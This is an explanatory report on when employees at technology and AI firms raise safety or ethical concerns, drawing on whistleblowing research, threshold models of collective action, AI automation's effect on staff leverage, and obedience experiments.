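# When employees at technology firms act on safety or ethical concerns, and whether it changes what the firms do

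## What counts as acting on a concern, and how its effects can be judged

A few of the technology employees who think their employer is doing something dangerous or wrong act on that concern. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) gives the examples of Jack Poulson, a senior scientist who quit Google over a plan to launch a censored search engine in China, and Frances Haugen, a data scientist who disclosed Facebook's own research on how the platform amplified hate and misinformation. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. Most employees with such concerns never act so visibly, and many do nothing.

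Researchers need to count the employees who stayed silent to learn what separates them from those who act. To judge whether acting changes what a firm does, they need some idea of what the firm would have done anyway.

### Exit, voice and the range of actions

The basic terms, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He wrote mainly about customers of a declining firm and members of a declining organisation, who can either leave (exit) or complain (voice). He defined voice broadly, as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad situation (quoted in Heins, 2020). For employees, exit means leaving the firm because of its conduct, quietly or with a public explanation. Voice means trying to change that conduct from inside, by objecting, petitioning, refusing a task or reporting.

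Managers learn much more from voice than from exit, because a complaint contains details that a silent departure does not (Hirschman 1980). An engineer who resigns without giving a reason might have disliked the pay, the commute or a weapons contract. Hirschman also thought that the subject of a grievance affects how people respond. In his examples, customers who dislike a food's taste or a car's looks buy another brand, but they complain if the product is unsafe. He thought this was because people sometimes find working for the public good rewarding in itself, which he had underrated until the American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings. If this also holds for employees, safety and ethical concerns should produce more voice than ordinary grievances do, but his evidence came from customers, citizens and shareholders.

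Employees mostly act in one of seven ways, listed here roughly in order of how much they stand to lose: objecting privately to a manager, refusing a task, signing an internal petition, reporting to a regulator, leaking, protesting publicly and resigning. Abdalla's ratings give this order some support. He compiled 37 types of action and asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft employees, all of whom had taken part in activism, to pick the most and least risky from sets of four. They rated violence the riskiest category, followed by quitting and then protest, with leaks and legal routes near the middle. They generally thought riskier actions were more effective (the correlation was 0.58), but they put quitting in the lower half for impact. They also thought that resigning in open protest achieved much more than resigning quietly, with little extra risk. Only five people completed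 the full exercise, and Abdalla is arguing for more radical tactics, so the scores show what some activists believe rather than what happens to people who act.

The order also depends on circumstances. Resigning is a small sacrifice for an engineer with another job offer but a large one for an engineer whose visa depends on the job. Abdalla points out that a firm can easily replace two protesting workers but not 2,000. Numbers are therefore one source of employees' leverage, meaning the harm they can do to the firm by withdrawing their work or public support.

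Whistleblowing overlaps with several of the seven. *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the usual definition, which is disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to act. The paper classes whistleblowing as a form of voice. Some earlier writers had reserved the word for people who went to outsiders, but Near and Miceli included complaints inside the organisation, partly because nobody had yet shown that internal and external complaints worked differently. They also included people whose job is to report problems, such as internal auditors, so a safety tester at an AI company can be a whistleblower by reporting such practices as part of the job.

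### From noticing to acting

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how much has to happen before anyone acts. An AI company trains a new model, and a routine safety test reveals that users could get it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misstates the test results.

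Before reporting a concern, an employee would have to pass through roughly the stages that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed for bystanders in an emergency. CNM, a community college in New Mexico, teaches a version in which a bystander notices the event, interprets it as an emergency, takes responsibility, knows how to help, and then helps. For an employee, the equivalent steps are noticing the conduct, judging it wrong, feeling responsible, choosing a channel, and acting.

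Most of the company's staff never see the test result, so they drop out at the start. Some of those who do see it will not judge the conduct wrong. Near and Miceli expected this judgement to depend on whether the conduct conflicts with the observer's own values or the organisation's stated ones, and on whether the evidence is unambiguous. The evidence here is ambiguous, because a colleague could honestly believe that the safeguards will hold.

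Employees who notice a problem may also stay silent because they assume someone else is dealing with it. *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, by Bjørkelo and Bye, describes a model of whistleblowing in which observers ask whether anyone is already correcting the problem before they ask whether they should report it themselves. For example, each tester may assume that the head of safety has raised it.

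Employees then have to choose a channel for raising the concern, often more than once. An employee who gets no answer from a manager can give up or take the concern to someone else. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of the whistleblowers in their sample first reported to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to an outsider.

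The last step is to weigh the risks and go ahead. Everyone in Beri and Baker's cases did so, though they feared retaliation in at least 43% of the cases and doubted that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The true figures may be about twice as high, because the sources were often unclear.

Small losses at each step add up. If four in five people pass each of the five steps, about 33% of staff act (0.8⁵). Among those who noticed the conduct, the share is 41%. Real decisions are probably less orderly, since someone who sees no safe way to report may go back and decide that the problem was not so serious. But the sequence helps to explain why more people say they would report than do (the intention–action gap). Survey respondents who are given a clear-cut hypothetical case skip the first two steps.

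### The denominator problem

Famous cases are a poor guide to what makes people act. Beri and Baker drew their 30 whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. At least 87% appeared to have some moral motive, but the sample includes no colleagues who stayed silent. Those colleagues may have been just as likely to hold the same convictions, so the sample can't show whether moral conviction sets whistleblowers apart.

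Beri and Baker acknowledge that an ideal dataset would also include reports that failed and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They collected notes on colleagues who kept quiet, but found these too sparse and imprecise to publish. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of their cases, but this figure probably overstates the risk to an ordinary employee, because a complaint that a manager handles quietly and well is unlikely to make the employee well known enough to be included.

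A rate of action is the number of people who acted divided by the number who saw the conduct and could have acted. News stories usually give only the first number, but three objectors would be a rate of 60% if five people knew and 1% if 300 did.

Surveys can estimate how many employees see wrongdoing and how many of them report it. Bjørkelo and Bye describe the method of the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which has surveyed federal employees since the 1980s. The board first asks respondents whether they have personally observed any of 18 kinds of wrongdoing in the past year, then which was the most serious and whether they reported it. It can then separate people who saw nothing, people who saw something and reported it, and "silent observers", who saw something and did not report it. Some researchers instead show respondents a definition of whistleblowing and ask whether it fits them.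 A "no" is then hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who kept quiet or from someone who had nothing to report.

Surveys still miss whatever no respondent recognised or admitted to seeing. For corporate fraud, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of cases come to light in normal times. The estimate uses the unusual scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients came under after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. If extra scrutiny exposes three times as much fraud as usual, and Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other firms, then ordinary monitoring catches at most one fraud in three. It may catch fewer, since the extra scrutiny must have missed some too.

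Tech workers' private objections and quiet resignations seldom reach the newspapers, so public records over-represent actions in which employees risk or give up more. The participation rate also depends on who is counted. A petition with 1,000 signatures at a firm of 50,000 has been signed by 2% of the staff, but perhaps by most of those who had heard of the project. Contractors make the count harder still, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats their coverage under whistleblower protections as an open question.

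### Grading what the firm does

What firms do after employees act can be placed on four levels.

1. No change. The firm carries on with the work, whatever it says about listening.
2. A new process or set of principles, such as a review board, a reporting hotline or a published code. The disputed work may continue.
3. A reversed decision. The firm cancels a project, lets a contract lapse or withdraws a policy.
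4. A change in the world that displacement does not undo.

Displacement happens when one firm drops a project and another takes it over. The first firm's employees have won, but the thing they objected to still gets built. Hirschman noticed something similar among customers. If dissatisfied buyers keep switching between equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none has a reason to improve. Engineers who move between labs with the same practices may likewise replace one another, leaving the labs with no reason to change. Displacement can also be partial, where the second firm takes longer, charges more or does the job worse, so the fourth level is a matter of degree. Judging it requires following the project after it leaves the first firm.

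OpenAI's exit contracts show the difference between the third and fourth levels. In May 2024 news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising it, by threatening to take away their vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements, a third-level effect because the company reversed a decision. But as Bullock and Arnold point out, the law that had allowed such contracts stayed in place, and any other AI company could still write one. Near and Miceli give an example of the fourth level. Some firms once required their employees to buy the company's products, but employees refused to accept the rule, and firms can no longer legitimately demand this.

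The OpenAI episode also shows how an action can be wrongly credited with a change. The "right to warn" letter appeared a few weeks after the company had backed down, so it cannot have caused the reversal, although a chronology that listed both under 2024 might suggest that it did. Former employees may still deserve credit if they revealed the contracts, but the order of events alone does not establish that.

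Even when a change follows a protest, the protest may not have caused it. Customers, journalists and regulators often press a firm at the same time as its staff, and some projects are already failing commercially. Employees also choose which concerns to raise. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% named the prospect of getting results as one of the two things most likely to make them report. If people mostly speak up where they expect to succeed, firms with active staff will look responsive even if the activism adds little. Near and Miceli also expected an organisation to stop a disputed activity more readily when it has an alternative, and a firm in that position may have been close to stopping anyway.

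Employee action can also be wrongly recorded as a failure. Managers may refuse a demand in public, then quietly turn down the next contract of the same kind.

Internal documents from the time and comparisons with similar firms where nobody objected are better evidence of employees' influence than the order of events, but both are rare. At a minimum, a case history should establish how many of those who could have acted did so, what they asked for, what they lost by acting, what the firm did, and whether someone else then did the work they had objected to.

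### Illegal conduct and lawful but dangerous work

Most research on whistleblowing concerns conduct that breaks a law or a rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board's list includes bribery, and the most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases was fraud (23%), followed by safety violations (20%). An employee who reports fraud can cite a statute and an agency that enforces it. In some American programmes, the employee can also collect a share of the fine.

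Staff at AI companies more often object to things that are legal. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, it is highly uncertain whether the company broke any law by releasing the dangerous model, and an employee who told a government agency about it might have had no legal remedy if fired. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, California's whistleblower statute covered only disclosures about violations of law, and SB 53, which has since become law, was still a bill.

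Near and Miceli's definition does not fully settle whether such objections count as whistleblowing. It covers immoral practices as well as illegal ones, but excludes attempts to change practices that an organisation has legitimate authority to pursue, and they based legitimacy on what the organisation's members and society accept. Whether an engineer who protests against a lawful military contract is a whistleblower would then depend on how many other people find the contract unacceptable. The term "voice" covers the protest in either case.

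When employees have no law to point to, colleagues are more likely to disagree about whether anything is wrong, there may be no regulator to tell, and the person who speaks up has less protection. These obstacles suggest that a smaller share of observers will act at AI companies than in surveys about fraud and bribery. But Hirschman expected hazards to the public in particular to prompt voice, which suggests a larger share. Reporting rates for fraud could therefore overstate or understate how often observers at an AI lab will act.

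## Theories of when staff act and when firms give way

Social scientists often model a decision like speaking up at work as a comparison of benefits and costs. An employee acts if

p × G + C > K

where p is how much acting raises the chance that the firm changes course, G is the good that the change would do, C is the value of a clear conscience, and K is the expected personal cost. All four are the employee's own estimates, so colleagues who know the same facts can decide differently. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used an inequality of this form in 1968 to explain why people vote when a single vote almost never decides an election. Their answer was that many voters feel a duty to vote. Much the same may be true of an employee who adds a name to a petition that already has 3,000.

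Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer thinks objecting would raise the chance of stopping a dangerous release by two percentage points. She would give up $500,000 to see it stopped and $15,000 to feel that she had done the right thing, so objecting is worth $25,000 to her (2% of $500,000, plus $15,000). If she sees a 10% chance that objecting will lose her a job worth $200,000 more to her than the next best one, her expected cost is $20,000 and she objects. If she sees a 15% chance, her expected cost is $30,000 and she keeps quiet. Few people do sums like this, but the example shows how a small change in perceived risk can silence someone who cares a lot.

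People should be more willing to act when they are senior, have documents, or work for a firm that has listened before, because each of these raises p. When many colleagues also object, retaliation is less likely, which lowers K, but each person's contribution is also less necessary, which lowers p.

The good done by acting (G) depends on how bad the conduct is and on whether another firm would do the same work anyway. An engineer who expects a competitor to build the same system within months may put G near zero, however dangerous she thinks the system is. Staff at firms in a close race should therefore be less inclined to act than staff whose employer is the only one able to do the work.

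Conscience explains actions that have almost no chance of changing the firm, such as resigning quietly. It should motivate people whose own work contributes to the harm more than people who only hear about it. It also suggests that managers can easily resolve some objections without stopping the project, because someone who mainly wants to avoid contributing to the harm may accept a transfer to another team.

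Employees with savings, outside job offers and secure immigration status should act more often because they have less to lose. Anonymous channels should also help, though less than they might seem to, because managers find anonymous complaints harder to check and easier to ignore.

The inequality is hard to refute if researchers infer C, the strength of a person's conscience, from what that person did, because they can then attribute any sacrifice to a strong conscience and any silence to a weak one. To test the inequality, they have to measure its terms before people act or change one of them. If a credible guarantee against dismissal produced no extra reports, or if people were just as likely to object when they thought objecting was hopeless, the inequality would be missing whatever drives the decision.

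### Thresholds and cascades

So far p and K have been fixed numbers, but both depend on what other employees do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) analysed choices that depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will, which is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter used riots as his main example, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes too. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it.

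Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and all of them can see the signatures on a petition. Each employee has a threshold, which is the number of people who must sign before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1. Those two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 sign.

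Suppose someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition stops at one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, if r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion of people with a threshold of x or less, then

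r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops when F(r) = r. The sudden jumps don't depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, no more than about six people join. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread supplies enough people with low thresholds to start things off.

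Two workforces with nearly the same opinions can therefore behave very differently by chance alone. Granovetter supposed that groups of 100 form at random from a large population in which thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of the groups contain nobody willing to go first. Another 14% contain exactly one person willing to go first and nobody who would join after just one person had acted. So about half of the groups produce no action or a single objector, although they all come from the same population. If Google's staff protest and another firm's do not, that is weak evidence that Google's staff care more.

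Friendships also affect whether people join. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people out of 100 have joined, just short of his threshold. But 15 of his 20 friends are among them, and if he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can stop a cascade too. When Granovetter's team added such ties to a simulation of the group with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100.

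Organisers can get past a gap in the thresholds by keeping a letter private until a set number of people have signed. In the firm where only one person acted, two people have a threshold of 2. If a trusted organiser promises to publish the letter only once it has three names, those two can safely sign along with the person whose threshold is 0. Once the letter is published, the person with threshold 3 adds a fourth name, and eventually all 100 sign, although nobody's threshold has changed. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed similar models at about the same time, found that one group can have several stable outcomes. Here, one signature and 100 signatures are both stable, and the promise moves the staff from one signature to 100.

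In practice, organisers have to guess their colleagues' thresholds. If they require too few signatures before releasing the letter, cautious people won't sign, and if they require too many, the letter may never come out.

The model also implies that it is harder to infer changes in opinion from changes in the number of people who act. Thirteen people signed the "right to warn" letter of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many more staff may have become worried, but they may also have expected more of their colleagues to sign, and the two letters asked for different things.

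Granovetter accepted that his model would be of little interest, and in effect false, if nearly everyone had a threshold of 0% or 100%, because people would then be ignoring one another. He also assumed that nobody who joins would want to leave as numbers grow. But a cautious person might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%, fearing that so large a riot would bring reprisals. An employee who thinks a petition has plenty of names without hers also breaks this assumption.

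Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. The best test Granovetter could cite was a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance, which makes the model look more accurate than it was. A petition would allow a cleaner test. Organisers could show a running count of signatures to a random half of the staff. If the count made no difference to who signed, thresholds would not explain much.

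### Hidden preferences

Employees can respond only to the opposition they can see. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article about the East European revolutions of 1989, that people under social pressure misstate what they want. He called this preference falsification. Each person weighs the penalties for speaking honestly against the discomfort of pretending. When most people pretend, a government can look secure to outsiders, its own officials and even its opponents, although many citizens would turn against it if a few others did so first. Kuran thought this was why almost nobody had foreseen the revolutions.

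At a firm, the discomfort of pretending is part of C in the decision inequality. Discontent can build for years without anyone signing anything, and managers who judge morale by what staff tell them will be surprised when it comes out. Granovetter described a related problem, pluralistic ignorance. If people who have already decided to act keep it to themselves, others don't know that their thresholds have been met, so they don't act either. An anonymous poll could then produce a protest just by showing employees what their colleagues think.

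Interviews after a successful protest are poor evidence for Kuran's account, because people who went along with management now have a reason to say they objected all along. A better test would compare anonymous and named answers to the same question before any protest starts. If the answers matched, staff who stayed silent probably did so because they were content.

### When the firm gives way

Even a large protest may fail. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) wrote that hardly anyone had studied when whistleblowers succeed in stopping wrongdoing, and proposed a theory. They counted whistleblowing as effective if the wrongdoing ends at least partly because of it and within a reasonable time.

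Near and Miceli base their theory on power, which they had already used to explain firms' responses in their 1985 paper. A firm is more likely to stop wrongdoing if it depends on the objector, for example because nobody else understands a critical system, and less likely if it depends on the wrongdoing. A bank that makes half of its profit from a fraudulent product has a strong reason to fight even its best employee. Near and Miceli also expected whistleblowers to succeed more often when they have convincing evidence, when the conduct is clearly illegal, and when the person who receives the complaint is powerful.

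The idea extends to lawful projects. A firm that cares only about its own interests should give way if

D + T + R > V

where D, T and R are the losses it expects from departures, delay and damage to its reputation if it carries on, and V is the value of the project. V should include only what the firm would lose by stopping. If the same engineers could earn nearly as much on something else, V is small even for a large contract.

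In an invented example, a firm has a military contract worth $50 million in profit, and managers expect ten engineers to resign if the firm keeps it. They estimate that replacing the engineers would cost $15 million ($1.5 million each), delays to other products $12 million, and lost sales and recruits $10 million. The total of $37 million is less than the profit, so the firm keeps the contract. If they expected 20 resignations and the other costs stayed the same, the total would be $52 million, and dropping the contract would be cheaper.

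But managers can also offer less than staff asked for. Suppose that an ethics review board would cost $1 million and persuade ten of the 20 engineers to stay. The firm would lose $38 million instead of $50 million if it set up the board and kept the contract. We would therefore expect firms to announce new processes more often than they reverse decisions. Staff who want a reversal have to convince managers that they won't settle for a review board.

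Managers are also less likely to give way if they doubt that staff will carry out a threat. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, the threat was credible partly because Microsoft had said it would hire them. Managers may refuse even a demand that is easy to meet if they think giving way would encourage more of them.

Some evidence suggests that legal protection for objectors does not change firms' behaviour much, although in theory it should help objectors by making retaliation more expensive. In *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, Near, Dworkin and Miceli (1993) compared American states with and without whistleblower statutes, among other evidence, and concluded that legal procedures did not seem to make organisations respond better. Procedures that organisations designed for themselves had more positive effects. However, firms that set up good procedures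 may already have been more willing to listen, so the procedures may explain only part of the difference.

A firm's dependence on its staff would not decide the outcome if firms gave way to easily replaced staff as often as to scarce specialists, or dropped their most valuable projects as readily as marginal ones. Nor would it if firms gave way when the losses from a protest were plainly smaller than the project's value to the firm (V), which might happen because managers privately agree with their staff. A fair comparison needs estimates of V made before the protest, because executives who have just cancelled a project have reason to describe it as unimportant.

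### Automation and the leverage of AI lab staff

By this theory, the technical staff of frontier AI labs should have a lot of leverage. An essay published by Brookings, an American think tank, suggests that they "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history" and reports that lab executives privately agree. But some researchers worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems automate more of the work of building new models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

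The argument is that if AI agents can do the work, a resignation harms the lab less, D and T fall, and the lab can ignore objections it would once have had to take seriously.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks without human help in October 2026, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

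These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so the agents' abilities may not have doubled. Anthropic has published a figure that is closer to a share of all the work. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

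OpenAI's survey of 101 people bears more directly on employees' leverage. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, or about four people in a team of ten. Researchers would probably give up fewer colleagues in practice, but a manager who values the agents similarly will be less afraid of four resignations than before.

The main reply is that the people who are still needed may gain leverage. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has analysed a version of this for coding. If other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, for instance, output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the bottleneck may not be strict. Where it is, the lab depends on whoever does the remaining work. Suppose agents take over half of the work of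 100 researchers and the lab keeps 50. Each resignation then removes 2% of the human capacity the lab still needs, compared with 1% before.

A delay may also set a firm back further when progress is faster. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. At that pace, a firm loses as much progress in a one-month delay as it used to lose in almost two months.

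Some evidence suggests that people remain the bottleneck at OpenAI. In September the company said that staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, Fortune reports. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work they delegated. But several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of it. Research ideas may not keep coming from people, either. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas, The Rundown AI reports.

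For now, automation probably shifts leverage from many employees to a few more than it reduces the total. Staff who monitor training runs or fix routine failures lose some, while those who choose research directions keep theirs or gain. This makes collective action harder even if total leverage stays the same. A lab can pay 50 people more generously than 100 and choose them more carefully for loyalty. A smaller group is also less likely to include somebody who will go first. If 1% of people would act alone, as in Granovetter's example of evenly spread thresholds, the probability that a randomly chosen group includes none of them is 37% for a group of 100 and about 61% for a group of 50. Fewer employees would also see a dangerous test result if AI agents run the tests. However, 50 people who know one another may find it easier to agree on a joint demand.

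If automation is eroding leverage, labs should become less willing to pay to keep researchers, and protests of a given size should achieve less than they used to. The claim that leverage is concentrating would be wrong if senior researchers could leave without visibly affecting a lab's schedule. Neither test is possible yet with public data. After the July 2026 letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training, which Fortune attributes partly to the rising concern. That suggests staff still had some influence, although the incidents that alarmed them had also alarmed the rest of the industry.

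## Experiments that give people a chance to refuse or report

Psychologists can measure the intention–action gap by comparing two groups of similar people. Someone asks people in the first group to do something wrong, without telling them that the request is a test. People in the second group only read or hear about the request and predict how they would respond. The groups have to be separate because people who have just said they would refuse may then refuse just to be consistent.

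In an experiment that Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published in 2012, a researcher asked students at a Dutch university to help him recruit others for a risky study of sensory deprivation by writing a message that hid the risks. The students could report the study to a research committee through a postbox in the room. According to Vaia's study guide *Disobedience and whistle blowing*, 76.5% of the 149 students wrote the message, 14.1% refused and 9.4% reported the study. Of another 138 students who only heard the scenario, 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report the study, about twice the actual rate of refusing and seven times the actual rate of reporting.

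Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, describe a larger version with 600 students at the University of Palermo, whom they assigned at random to six groups. A psychologist told each student that he had kept people in isolation for 24 hours, that some had hallucinated or become anxious or depressed, and that he had refused to let some of them leave. He now planned to isolate people for 72 hours, and said his career mattered more to him than anyone's safety. He wanted the student to write an enthusiastic message for the university newspaper that left out the dangers. Only 21% of the students refused, but 86% of those who read a description of the scene said they would refuse.

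Part of that 65-point gap may come from the question "What would you do?", which Bocchiaro and Zimbardo warn may have hinted that something was wrong. Some students who wrote the message may also have thought they were doing the researcher a favour. Even so, the gap is a serious problem for research on whistleblowing, much of which relies on hypothetical dilemmas. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers who use them often acknowledge in their limitations sections that people may not do what they say they would.

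Fear of punishment can't explain why most of the students complied. The psychologist had already paid them €4, and they had signed a form saying that they could withdraw without losing it. The personal cost (K) in the decision inequality was little more than the awkwardness of saying no to his face. Employees have much more to lose. Whistleblowing harmed career prospects in 43–57% of Beri and Baker's cases, and staff at an AI company may also have equity at stake. But employees often have weeks to think and colleagues to consult, while the students had two minutes alone. The students also had unusually clear evidence, because the psychologist admitted both the danger and his plan to hide it. The share of employees who refuse could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

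### Company in refusing

For the other four groups, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo changed one feature of the situation at a time.

| Situation | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| The student is alone with the psychologist | 21% |
| The psychologist mentions that other students have refused | 26% |
| The student has just turned down an unethical request from a professor | 42% |
| The psychologist also wants the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
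| Two other students object and refuse in the same room | 76% |
| The student only predicts what they would do | 86% |

The two students who refused first were actors. Their effect fits Granovetter's idea that many people will act once enough others have. Hearing about refusals had little or no effect, as the rise from 21% to 26% could easily be due to chance. An engineer may also be more affected by two teammates who decline a task in front of her than by news that somebody in another office did. But the actors also objected repeatedly and sat beside the student during the writing period, so we can't separate the effect of their presence from that of the pressure they applied.

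Watching others can lead people to obey as well as to refuse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo recount that 90% of participants rebelled after watching several others rebel, and 92% gave the maximum shock after watching someone else give it.

Some of the Palermo students refused for reasons that had little to do with ethics. One thought the research was valuable and refused only because of the meetings. Two others said they would have written the message if the actors hadn't objected. The professor had first asked one group to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him, and the students who turned him down may have refused to write the message simply to be consistent. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded the five who agreed to testify. Even if all five had written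 the message, the refusal rate in that group would have been 40% instead of 42%.

### Personality

Students who scored low on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to refuse. The scale measures submission to authority, aggression towards people whom authorities target, and attachment to convention. The odds of refusing were about a third lower for a student who scored ten points higher, or about one standard deviation. By comparison, the two actors multiplied the odds by more than 12. Men and women were equally likely to refuse.

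Evidence on other traits is mixed. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites a laboratory study in which people could report a researcher's misconduct to an ethics committee. None of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality predicted who did. This is weak evidence that personality is irrelevant, because such experiments produce few whistleblowers. The 9.4% who reported in the 2012 experiment were only 14 people, too few to reveal a moderate difference in personality.

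Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) did find that employees who were more altruistic or more concerned about ethics were more likely to report wrongdoing. In their experiment, as *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes it, a manager's wrongdoing benefits an employee at a third party's expense, and the employee can report it at a cost. These traits may matter more in this kind of game because nobody pressures the employee face to face.

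Reporting rates in such games are hard to compare with the 9% who reported in 2012. A game usually lists reporting as one of a few options and explains what each one does, whereas the Dutch students had to realise, halfway through another task, that they should report the request. Games can therefore produce much higher rates, even though players often have to pay to report. *Who Gets Stitches?* (Sommerfeldt, 2021) cites an experiment by Stikeleather in which 41.4% reported misconduct to their employer without any reward.

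### Loyalty and closeness to the wrongdoer

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, tested whether valuing loyalty makes people less willing to report. They had 142 online workers each write a short essay on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The workers then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, those who had argued for justice averaged 4.98 and those who had argued for loyalty 4.47, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. When Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations. The essays made the most difference when the offender was a friend or relative, and almost none when the offender was a stranger.

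Another of their experiments measured what people did. In it, 157 people wrote about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then saw a typing task that a previous worker had apparently done badly. Those who wrote about fairness were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to recommend blocking that worker from future studies and to report a breach of the rules. This effect was about as large as those on stated intentions. Answers to hypothetical questions may therefore be a reasonable guide to what makes people more likely to report, even if they badly overstate how many will. Asking people directly what drives whistleblowing seems to work less well. Participants in a survey described in Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* overrated organisational factors.

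More recent experiments suggest that the effect of the essays is smaller than it first appeared. *Conflicting Loyalties* (Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) used similar essays in two experiments, with 393 and 192 online workers, and found no significant overall difference in either. The fairness groups reported slightly more, by roughly 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations, about half of the original effect on behaviour. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take around 1,100 people. An April 2025 experiment on how team and organisational identity affect reporting had about 2,400 participants, which is better suited to detecting small effects. It is registered as *Misconduct reporting and identity* (2026).

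Van Houwelingen and colleagues argue that loyalty can also encourage reporting, because people may feel loyal to society as well as to their colleagues. They expected loyalty to society to prevail when people think more abstractly, as people tend to do about distant events. In their second experiment, they told some participants that the bad work was a day old and others that it was a year old. Among those who had written about loyalty, the average reporting score was 4.44 for day-old work and 5.09 for year-old work. Among those who had written about fairness, it fell from 5.41 to 4.76, which the researchers hadn't predicted. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant, but neither change would be significant by itself in a standard two-sided test.

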